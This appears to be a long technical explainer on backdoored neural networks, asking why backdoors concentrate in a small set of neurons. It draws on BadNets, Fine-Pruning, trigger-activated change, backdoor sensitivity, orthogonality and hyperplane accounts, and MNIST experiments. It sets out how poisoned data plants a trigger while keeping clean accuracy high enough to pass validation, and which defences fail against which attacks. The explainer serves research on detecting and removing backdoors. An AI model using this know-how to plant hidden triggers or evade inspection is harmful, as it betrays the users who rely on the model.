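# Why backdoors in neural networks concentrate in a small set of neurons

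## What a backdoor is and how researchers measure which neurons carry it

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or other property that an attacker has chosen. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network behaves normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a classifier of US street signs that labelled ordinary stop signs correctly but labelled one with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs by less than 1%.

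Training a network is expensive, so many users pay an outside company to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. In both cases, someone else has had a chance to insert a backdoor. Others train on public data, where an attacker can add altered examples. Gu and his co-authors also noticed that the trigger activated neurons that stayed idle on clean inputs. Many later studies have found that a small share of a network's neurons carries the backdoor.

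### Neurons, layers and channels

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list. A neuron is the unit that produces one number in the new list, and that number is its activation, or output. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. For a whole layer $i$ this gives

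$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image. The last produces one score per class, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the network's answer.

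Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The results form a grid called a channel, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Strictly speaking, each cell in the grid is a neuron, but all the cells in a channel share one filter, so researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single neuron. When Liu and colleagues write about pruning a neuron, they mean removing one output channel. Xu and Koffas (2025) count neurons the same way in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

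Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower its average loss on inputs with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the right label. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. This is 0 when the probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 3 when it is 5%.

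Defenders have two basic ways to alter a trained network. Pruning sets a neuron's weights or output to zero, so it no longer takes part in the calculation. Fine-tuning trains the network further, in this case on a small set of clean data. Fine-tuning is fast because the weights already start near good values. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network AlexNet within an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

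### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

In the most common attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. In the street sign example, the attacker pastes the sticker onto pictures of stop signs and relabels them as speed limit signs. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. Xu and Koffas use 5% as their default and also test their own attack at 0.5%. The data's owner then trains the network as usual. Every poisoned image pairs the sticker with the label "speed limit", so training adjusts the weights to react to the sticker, because this lowers the loss.

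In one variant, the clean-label attack, the attacker alters the images but not their labels, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. An attacker who runs the training can also change the training procedure or set some weights by hand.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, write the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses, and Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, give nearly the same formula. In a common notation it is

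$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\delta(x)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's prediction on a clean input $x$ with true label $y$, $\delta(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. The left-hand loss is low when the network classifies clean inputs correctly, and the right-hand loss is low when it assigns triggered inputs to the target class.

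The formula gives the two losses equal weight, but training on a poisoned dataset usually does not. At a poisoning rate of 5%, clean examples get 95% of the weight in the average loss, nineteen times as much as triggered ones. The attack still works, partly because the trigger is easy to learn. Xu and Koffas describe an earlier defence that relies on this, because the loss on poisoned examples falls much faster during training than the loss on the main task.

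Two percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted. Researchers often leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, since labeling a speed limit sign "speed limit" is no evidence that the sticker had an effect. For example, if 100 of 1,000 test images belong to the target class and the network assigns 891 of the other 900 to that class when they carry the trigger, the ASR is 99%. For attackers who want any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues use 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

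### Two senses of stealth

A user can look for a backdoor by testing the network's answers. Gu and colleagues assume a user who holds back some labelled data, the validation set, and accepts the network only if its accuracy there reaches a required level. This test covers very little. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank finds the classifier accurate on held-out applications, but the dishonest provider can sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. Inputs with the right change are so rare among ordinary applications that random spot checks miss them, and the provider needs only high clean accuracy to pass the bank's test.

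A user can also examine the network's weights and activations, and a backdoor is much harder to hide from this kind of inspection. A network may pass every validation test and still contain a neuron with abnormally large weights, or produce activations on triggered inputs that form a separate cluster. Xu and Koffas treat these as separate problems for the attacker. They use "parameter-space stealth" for hiding the backdoor in the weights and "feature-space stealth" for hiding it in the activations. An invisible trigger makes poisoned images hard for a person to spot in the data, but it doesn't guarantee either kind of stealth.

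Goldwasser and colleagues gave mathematical definitions that roughly match the two senses. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the network can find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. This is stricter than passing a validation test, because the algorithm can choose its queries. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two networks apart even when given all their weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they proved that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model, and a white-box undetectable one in models built from random features in either of two specific ways. They expect that backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning are not white-box undetectable, because existing statistical defences can detect them.

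### Measuring response and measuring cause

To say which neurons carry a backdoor, researchers need a number for each neuron. The simplest is the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced. They run each test image through the network twice, with and without the trigger, and record how far the neuron's output moves. For neuron $k$ of layer $l$, the TAC is the average of those distances over a dataset $D$:

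$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\rVert_2$$

$F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's output on input $x$. When the neuron is a channel, its output is a grid of numbers, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences between the two grids. Iwahana and colleagues instead average the signed difference, triggered minus clean. This keeps the direction of the change, but a rise on one image can cancel a fall on another.

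TAC measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger. Whether the backdoor depends on that neuron is a separate matter, and the same four researchers proposed a measure for it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compute the average cross-entropy on triggered inputs, prune one neuron, compute it again and subtract. The result is the neuron's backdoor sensitivity:

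$$\alpha(l,k) = L_{\mathrm{bd}}(F) - L_{\mathrm{bd}}\big(F_{-(l,k)}\big)$$

$F_{-(l,k)}$ is the network without that neuron. $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ compares the prediction with the true label, whereas the attacker's objective compares it with the target class. A working backdoor therefore makes $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ high, and a positive sensitivity means that removing the neuron lowers this loss and weakens the backdoor. The four count a neuron as a backdoor neuron when its sensitivity exceeds a threshold, so the number of backdoor neurons in a network depends partly on that threshold. In looser usage, a backdoor neuron is one whose removal clearly lowers the attack success rate.

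A made-up network with three neurons shows how much the two measures can differ. The network classifies a sign as "stop" or "speed limit". Neuron 1 adds its output to the score for "stop". Neuron 3 adds twice its output to the score for "speed limit". Neuron 2 adds its output equally to both scores, so it cannot affect the classification. The table gives the three outputs for two photographs of stop signs, with and without the sticker, and the measures calculated from them.

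| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A, clean | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Photo A, with sticker | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Photo B, clean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo B, with sticker | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| TAC | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Loss on triggered photos after removal | 6.00 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor sensitivity | −2.95 | 0 | 3.00 |

For neuron 2, the output changes by 5 on photo A and by 7 on photo B, so its TAC is 6. Sensitivity compares the intact network's loss with the loss after a neuron is removed. In the intact network, photo A with the sticker scores 3 + 6 = 9 for "stop" and 6 + 6 = 12 for "speed limit". "Speed limit" also leads by 3 on photo B. Softmax turns that lead into a probability of about 5% for the true label, "stop", which gives a loss of 3.05. Without neuron 3, "stop" leads by 3 on both photos and the loss falls to 0.05, so the sensitivity of neuron 3 is 3.00. Removing neuron 2 lowers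 both scores by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. Removing neuron 1 takes away the only evidence for "stop", and the loss rises to 6.00.

TAC ranks neuron 2 first, but pruning that neuron would not weaken the backdoor. TAC is probably a better guide in real networks than in this example, and researchers often treat a high TAC as a sign that the backdoor depends on the neuron. Iwahana and colleagues, for instance, call TAC an "oracle metric" for each neuron's contribution to the attack. But a high TAC alone shows only that the trigger changes the neuron's activation.

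Both measures need the trigger, which a defender normally does not have. Zheng and colleagues state that TAC is for studying backdoors and cannot serve as a defence, and the same is true of backdoor sensitivity. Practical defences have to rely on substitutes, such as properties of the weights or behaviour on clean data.

Backdoor sensitivity also has a weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge when they use it. It is measured by removing neurons one at a time, so it misses their joint effects. Suppose the small network above contained an exact copy of neuron 3 and passed on only the larger of the two outputs. Removing either neuron would change nothing, because the other would take over, so both would get a sensitivity of 0. Removing both would disable the backdoor completely, but someone who tested only single removals would conclude that no neuron carried it.

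Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, address this problem with the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among the players. They remove neurons in a random order, record how much the attack success rate (ASR) falls at each removal, and average each neuron's contribution over many orders. In the example with the copy, removing neuron 3 leaves the ASR at 100% in the half of the orders where its copy is still present and lowers it to 0% in the half where the copy has already been removed, so each of the two gets a value of 50 percentage points. An exact calculation would have to go through every possible order, which is infeasible for a real network, but Guan and colleagues found that 50 rounds of sampling were enough to locate the important neurons. They also have to reconstruct the trigger first, and the reconstructions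 differ somewhat from the originals in shape and colour.

### The claim

The claim under test is that few neurons carry a backdoor because the backdoor has to be stealthy. Zheng and colleagues state that a backdoored network always has one or more neurons closely tied to the trigger, and that pruning them greatly weakens the backdoor while the network keeps its performance on normal inputs. The usual explanation is that a backdoor spread over many neurons would disturb the ones that clean inputs rely on, so clean accuracy would fall and the user would notice. TAC and backdoor sensitivity can show how many neurons a backdoor uses, but they can't confirm this explanation, because a low count could have other causes, such as a trigger so simple that a few neurons are enough to detect it.

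## The argument from stealth to few neurons, and the step it leaves unproved

The argument from stealth has four steps:

1. The network must keep its clean accuracy high, because otherwise the user will reject it.
2. Changing neurons that clean inputs use would disturb the network's answers on clean inputs.
3. The backdoor must therefore sit in neurons that respond to the trigger and hardly to anything else.
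4. Such neurons are few, so few neurons carry the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues argue similarly. They list high validation accuracy among the attacker's goals. They infer from the success of backdoor attacks that networks have spare learning capacity, and look for it in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. But they also trained a network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so a backdoor doesn't have to use separate ones.

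The attacker needs high clean accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the backdoor must use a small set of neurons. Clean accuracy depends on the class scores, and each score is a sum of contributions from many neurons. The contributions can change while the total stays the same, so an attacker can alter neurons that clean inputs use without altering the answers. Even if a backdoor does need neurons that respond only to the trigger, the need for stealth is no reason to expect few of them. A network with 512 channels could use 5 or 200 of them for the trigger and do equally well on clean inputs.

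### How poisoned examples change a neuron

Training might supply the missing reason. Each training step depends on the gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Take a ReLU neuron $j$. On training example $i$ it receives the numbers $h_i$ from the previous layer, forms $z_{ij} = w_j\cdot h_i + b_j$, and outputs $a_{ij} = \max(0, z_{ij})$. The chain rule gives the gradient for its weights:

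$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial w_j} = g_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>0]\,h_i, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>0]$ equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. An example on which the neuron is off contributes nothing to the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights, because a tiny change to those weights would leave its output at zero. It also contributes nothing to the gradient for the outgoing weights, which is proportional to the neuron's output $a_{ij}$.

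A training step on $N$ examples, with poisoned examples $P$ and clean examples $C$, therefore changes the neuron's weights by

$$\Delta w_j = -\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in P,\; z_{ij}>0} g_{ij}h_i \;+ \sum_{i\in C,\; z_{ij}>0} g_{ij}h_i\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the neuron is off on every clean example, the right-hand sum is empty and the poisoned examples alone decide how the neuron changes. If it is on for clean examples too, they oppose the change to the extent that it raises their loss.

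With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes on the target class's score in proportion to the gap between the probability the network gives that class and the probability it should give. Take a batch of 5 poisoned examples and 95 clean ones from other classes, and suppose the network gives the target class a probability of 1% on all of them. The poisoned examples push the score up with a force of 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, and the clean ones push it down with a force of 95 × 0.01 = 0.95. If a neuron is equally active on all 100 examples, its influence on the target score grows until the probability reaches 5%, where the two forces balance. The network has then learned only how common the target label is. The trigger still has no effect, because that would require activity that differs between triggered and clean inputs.

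A backdoor can therefore form easily in neurons that clean inputs leave off, but this doesn't mean it will form in only a few. A poisoned stop sign image is an ordinary one with a trigger added, so it turns on most of the neurons that ordinary stop signs turn on, and all of those receive gradient from it. At the start of training, when the weights are random and symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, each neuron has a one-half chance of being on for a given input. A single poisoned image then sends gradient to about 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. In a convolutional layer it sends gradient to nearly every channel, because one active cell in a channel's grid is enough. The rule that an input doesn't update the neurons it leaves off also holds for only one step at a time, since changes in earlier layers can switch those neurons on. Only measurement can show whether real attacks produce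 gradients in just a few neurons, and researchers have tried this for malware classifiers and for training shared by several parties.

### Five channels or all 512

Suppose the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each of which outputs a single number. The target class's score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by a readout weight. In one design, the trigger raises five channels from 0 to 4, each with a readout weight of 0.5, which adds 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 to the target score. In another, the trigger raises all 512 channels by 0.039 at the same readout weight, which adds 512 × 0.039 × 0.5, or about 10. Neither design raises the target score on clean inputs, as long as these changes occur only when the trigger is present.

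Now suppose the five channels also fire at half strength on some clean inputs, perhaps because the sticker is yellow and they respond to anything yellow. Those inputs gain 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5. A stop sign on which "stop" led by 7 keeps its correct label, with a lead of 2. One on which "stop" led by 3 becomes a speed limit sign. (If every clean input gained the same 5, training could cancel it by lowering the target class's bias. The harm comes from inputs that gain more than others.)

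| Design | Added to the target score by the trigger's full response | Added on clean inputs | Lost if a defender prunes five of the channels involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 channels, selective | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 512 channels, selective | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 channels, half on for some clean inputs | 10 | 5 on those inputs | 10 |

The design that uses only five channels loses clean accuracy, while the one that uses all 512 keeps it. A search for backdoor neurons would also fail on the 512-channel design. Each channel has a TAC of about 0.04, and its backdoor sensitivity is close to zero because removing it reduces a gain of 10 by only 0.02.

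Spreading the response over all 512 channels can make the target class's score vary more on clean inputs, because every channel's ordinary variation now contributes to it. If each channel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's standard deviation is 0.5 × 0.1 × √512, or about 1.1, compared with 0.11 for five channels. The difference arises because the trigger moves the layer's output less far in the spread design. Measured as a distance in a space with one axis per channel, the shift is 0.04 × √512 ≈ 0.9, against 4 × √5 ≈ 8.9 with five channels. If the distances are equal, the extra variation disappears. A trigger that moves each of the 512 channels by 0.395, with readout weights of 0.049, also adds about 10 to the score, and the standard deviation on clean inputs is again 0.11.

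Under these conditions, clean accuracy depends on how far the trigger moves the layer's output and how much clean inputs vary in the same direction, not on the number of channels. Real clean inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Clean accuracy favours a concentrated backdoor if the directions with the least variation are single idle channels, and a distributed one if they are mixtures of many channels. The argument from stealth lacks the premise it needs about which of these is true. Xu and Koffas have since built a distributed backdoor that kept clean accuracy high.

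### What clean accuracy does require

The requirement can be stated without mentioning neurons at all. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, give a short proof for classifiers of molecules that works for any kind of input. Let $f_0$ be a clean classifier, and let $q(x)=1$ when input $x$ satisfies the trigger condition. The ideal backdoored classifier $f_{\mathrm{bd}}$ answers with the target class $t$ when $q(x)=1$ and copies $f_0$ otherwise. If $R$ is the share of clean inputs that a classifier gets wrong, then

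$$R(f_{\mathrm{bd}}) \le R(f_0) + \Pr\big[q(x)=1,\; y\neq t\big]$$

The two classifiers give the same answer when the condition fails. When it holds and the true label $y$ is the target class, the backdoored classifier is right. It can therefore make a new mistake only when a clean input of another class satisfies the condition. If one clean input in 1,000 does so, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

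A trained network only approximates this ideal, because training may also change its answers on inputs without the trigger. The authors add that a rare trigger can still produce unusual activations, so the bound covers stealth only as measured by clean accuracy. Even for this kind of stealth, the bound does not limit how many neurons compute the condition.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied a model small enough to solve exactly, in which training can produce a dedicated trigger detector or do without one. The clean data are two clouds of points, one per class, with normally distributed noise. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts it by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction, and gives it the other label. The classifier is

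$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

and the sign of $f$ decides the class. The squared term acts as a trigger detector when $u$ points along the trigger, since it grows quickly as an input moves in that direction. With $\beta$ held at zero there is no detector, and the network has only the weighted sum $w\cdot x$.

Both versions learn the backdoor. Without the detector, the poisoned examples tilt $w$ slightly, in proportion to $\pi\alpha$, which moves a triggered input's score in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. With the detector, the score moves in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. In both versions, clean accuracy differs from a clean model's only by terms of order $\pi^2$, which for 1% poisoning is on the order of one in 10,000. The first-order change is larger, but it shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so the loss of accuracy in one class cancels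 the gain in the other.

Clean accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the dedicated detector, but the detector works with a much weaker trigger. If clean accuracy is 93% and the attacker wants an ASR of 90%, then according to the formulas for rare poisoning, the attacker needs a shift of about 25 standard deviations of the noise without the detector and about 6 with it at 1% poisoning. At 0.01%, the shifts are about 250 and 19. The gap also appeared when Seddik and Seddik fitted the model to simulated data with the averages and variation of real images. For handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% poisoning and the same trigger, the ASR was 97% with the detector and 15% without.

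This suggests a different origin for backdoor neurons, in which training forms a detector because a detector makes a weak or rare trigger learnable. But the model has only one nonlinear unit, so we can't use it to determine whether a large network would form one detector or a hundred. Seddik and Seddik also set $u$ to the best direction by hand in their main results. When they trained $u$ instead, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. The formulas depend only on distances and angles, measured relative to the noise, so if $x$ is the output of a hidden layer, a trigger that changes one neuron's activation and a trigger that changes every neuron's activation can give identical results.

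### Spare capacity and early learning

Liu and colleagues gave spare capacity as the explanation, and later work made it precise. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers as, roughly, the number of sets of inputs, irrelevant to the clean data, that a classifier in the family can memorize on top of its real task. They prove that a successful backdoor poisoning attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for sets of triggered inputs. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) contains a more general version, in which a capacity of at least $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once.

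The number $k$ counts attacks, and each attack may use any number of neurons. For example, suppose a linear classifier receives 512 features, but the clean data vary in only 100 independent directions. The other 412 directions are free, meaning that adding weight along them does not change the difference between any two clean inputs' scores. A free direction may be a single feature that clean inputs never use or a combination of all 512 features. Capacity therefore explains why a backdoor fits into a network without displacing the main task, but not why it would take up few neurons.

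The speed of learning is a better reason. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They report results for 13 attacks after 10 passes through the training data and again after 100. With the BadNets patch, the ASR was 100% after 10 passes, while clean accuracy was 71% and later rose to 94%. For all 13 attacks, the ASR after 10 passes was at least 93%, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82%.

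A trigger that a network learns this quickly is probably simple, and a simple pattern may need only a few neurons to detect it. Stealth would then have little to do with how many neurons the backdoor uses. If so, triggers whose effect depends on the rest of the image should take longer to learn and use more neurons. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) describe such a trigger in *Training with More Confidence*. In their label-specific attack, the target label depends on the true label, so the network has to recognise a traffic sign before it can give the wrong answer. They note that the network learns this backdoor more slowly when few examples are poisoned. A defence that relies on backdoors being learned early failed against it, leaving the attack success rate at 94%.

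Neither group counted neurons, so the predicted link between how quickly a backdoor is learned and how many neurons it uses remains a guess. Early learning could even favour a distributed backdoor, because most neurons have no settled role at the beginning of training and a poisoned image sends gradient to a large share of them.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues built a theory on the early learning they observed. They treat training as two stages, in which the network first learns the backdoor and then the clean task, and ask why the second stage doesn't erase what the first one produced. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights after the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean stage. If the weights don't move too far, the network's output on a triggered input $x_b$ is approximately

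$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

The product on the right measures how much the clean stage changes the backdoor. If the gradient for the triggered input is orthogonal to the change in the weights, the product is zero and the backdoor survives.

The proof assumes that the two stages are distinct, that the gradient and the change in weights are perpendicular, and that the network is large enough for the approximation to hold. The second assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theory depends on measurements. To check the two stages, the researchers trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then only on clean data for 100. The long clean training didn't remove the backdoor, at least for this patch trigger. At the end, the attack success rate was still 100%, and clean accuracy was 91%.

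To check orthogonality, they measured the angle between the average gradient of the loss on clean samples and that on triggered samples. Following earlier work on deep networks, they treated an angle of about 70° as orthogonal. At the end of training, seven of the 13 attacks were above 70°, with BadNets highest at 79°, and an eighth was just below. The other five ranged from 43° to 65°. After 10 passes, when all 13 backdoors already worked, only BadNets was above 70°. So in most cases the network learned the backdoor first, and the gradients became nearly orthogonal later, if at all.

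Orthogonal gradients do not imply separate neurons. Two gradients that involve entirely different weights are orthogonal, but so are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which share both coordinates. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions that each use every coordinate are usually within a tenth of a degree of 90°. A large angle is therefore compatible with any number of neurons.

A small angle is more informative, because it requires both gradients to be sizeable on some of the same weights. In the composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary features from clean images, the angle was 43° and clean accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 93.8% for a network without a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which the trigger works on only one source class, the angles fell to between 47° and 53°, while clean accuracy stayed between 93.3% and 93.9%. These backdoors share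 weights with the clean task but reduce clean accuracy little or not at all, which is strong evidence against the claim that any such overlap would expose the attacker.

The researchers expected a large angle to make pruning effective, because the backdoor would be easier to separate from the clean task. They tested this with fine-pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues that combines pruning with fine-tuning. Here are seven of the CIFAR-10 results:

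| Attack | Trigger | Angle | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 79° | 1.5% |
| Lira | faint noise from a trained generator | 73° | 60.4% |
| SIG | fence-like pattern | 72° | 79.1% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 65° | 1.9% |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62° | 0.6% |
| Reflection | faint reflection | 61° | 99.9% |
| Composite | mix of ordinary features | 43° | 91.3% |

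The angle poorly predicts whether a backdoor sits in neurons that a defender can remove. BadNets, Reflection and the composite attack fit the expectation, but the other four attacks don't. Fine-pruning removed the WaNet and Instagram backdoors, whose angles are fairly small, and largely failed on Lira and SIG, whose angles are above 70°.

Two smaller experiments bear on the other explanations. The angle for BadNets rose from 60° to 69° to 76° in networks with four, six and eight convolutional layers, as expected if larger networks have more room to keep the two tasks apart. The researchers also replaced ReLU with softplus, a similar but smooth function whose slope never reaches zero. The angle dropped from 79° to 47°, while the ASR stayed at 100%. With tanhshrink, which is flat near zero, the angle was 77°. This pattern fits the gradient derivation above, since a neuron that is never fully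 off always receives some gradient from clean examples. But the evidence is thin because the comparison covers only one attack and one network design. The softplus network also reached only 87% clean accuracy, and without a clean softplus network for comparison, it's unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the backdoor.

Linearity, the other property in the paper's title, describes how neurons behave when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution on poisoned samples and labelled the top 3% "compromised". They then added random noise to these neurons' inputs and tested how well a linear formula predicted the change in their outputs. BadNets scored 0.99 and a clean network 0.47, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is probably because a strong trigger drives ReLU neurons far above zero, where output rises in proportion to input. The researchers chose 3%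 in advance, so it is not evidence that a backdoor occupies 3% of a network.

### Triggered inputs on a hyperplane

Wang and colleagues explain the same linearity by the shape of the trigger. A patch overwrites certain pixels and leaves the others alone. If the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $t$ holds the patch's pixel values, then a triggered image is

$$\delta(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

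where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (In this formula $t$ is the pattern and not the target class.) All triggered images have the same values on the overwritten pixels, so they all satisfy one equation, $Ax = b$, where $A$ is the matrix with $m$ on its diagonal and $b = At$. Wang and colleagues call the set of solutions a hyperplane, which is the counterpart of a plane in a space with many dimensions. For a patch of several pixels it is strictly the intersection of several hyperplanes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours fixes 27 of them. The theorem states that if the attack always works and no other trigger does, the backdoor's region in the space of inputs is exactly this set.

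A single neuron can check such an equation. For a patch of pure black and white, it needs a weight of +1 on each white pixel, −1 on each black pixel and 0 everywhere else. The weighted sum reaches its maximum only when the whole patch matches, and the bias can keep the neuron off otherwise. One neuron is therefore enough for a fixed patch, whether or not the attacker needs to hide anything. There is no such simple equation for a trigger that warps the whole image or combines ordinary features, so the network may need more neurons.

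But the network may use more than one neuron even if one is enough. Wang and colleagues themselves write that a backdoor makes "a large percentage of neurons" in a layer operate on the same linear piece of their activation function, so that the layer becomes close to linear. If that is right, the trigger affects much of the layer, though the attack may not depend on every affected neuron.

Their main illustration can't show how many neurons a backdoor normally occupies, because they made the backdoored network with a training method that guarantees that only certain neurons contain the backdoor. They compared this ResNet-18 with a clean one and found that the backdoor neurons had positive inputs to their activation functions when the trigger was present. They report the same activation pattern in other models and layers. They also used the idea to build a defence that resets neurons which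 are on for almost every input, and it lowered the attack success rate by a factor of about 55 on average. The defence also discards suspicious training images, so this result doesn't show how much resetting the neurons contributed.

Wang and colleagues also discuss natural backdoors, which are patterns in ordinary training data so strongly tied to one class that they work like a trigger. If natural backdoors are also concentrated in a few neurons, an attacker's wish to stay hidden can't be the general explanation, since no attacker planted them.

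### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations all allow for a backdoor that doesn't harm clean accuracy, but they differ on how many neurons it should use and what would change that number.

| Explanation | Number of neurons it predicts | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy requires a selective response | Any number | Equally selective backdoors cost more clean accuracy when more neurons carry them |
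| ReLU neurons learn only from inputs that turn them on | At most those that triggered inputs turn on | Neurons that triggered inputs never turned on during training carry the backdoor |
| Large networks have spare capacity | Any number | Backdoors overlap with the clean task just as much in larger networks |
| Networks learn simple triggers early | Few for simple triggers, more for complex ones | Simple and complex triggers use equally many |
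| Clean and backdoor gradients are orthogonal | Any number | Clean training leaves backdoors intact even when the gradients overlap strongly |
| Patch triggers define a hyperplane | One is enough for a fixed patch | A fixed patch works only through a large number of neurons |
| A dedicated detector makes weak triggers learnable | At least one, with the greatest benefit when poisoning is rare | Networks learn weak triggers just as easily without a detector |

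Only the accounts based on early learning and on the shape of the trigger give a reason to expect few neurons, and both rely on the trigger being simple. An experiment could separate the effect of simplicity from that of stealth by varying the trigger's complexity while holding clean accuracy and attack success rate constant. If complex triggers use more neurons, simplicity explains at least part of the concentration. If the number stays the same, simplicity is probably not the cause, and the argument from stealth would still need evidence that clean inputs vary least along single neurons.

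## Traffic signs and digits: the first backdoor neurons

The claim that few neurons carry a backdoor goes back to *BadNets*. Few people were working on the problem when the paper appeared in August 2017. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of its three authors, said in NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable 'Backdoors'* (2017) that "no one is thinking about this issue".

An attacker could easily build a backdoored classifier from three networks, with one for the normal answers, another for the wrong ones, and a third that detects the trigger and chooses between them. But the user usually fixes the number of layers and neurons in advance, so they would notice the extra networks. Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network could do all three jobs if the attacker changed only its weights. It could, and they then looked for the neurons that detected the trigger.

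### Digits

Gu and colleagues' first network classified small grey images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, each of which takes in every output of the previous layer, and an output layer with a score for each of the ten digits. A version trained only on clean images classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the clean images. They poisoned the training set by adding copies of some images with the trigger inserted.

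In one attack, the trigger made the network read one particular digit as another. The researchers tried all 90 pairs of digits with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly below. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In another attack, called all-to-all, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one, so that it read a 3 as a 4. The clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

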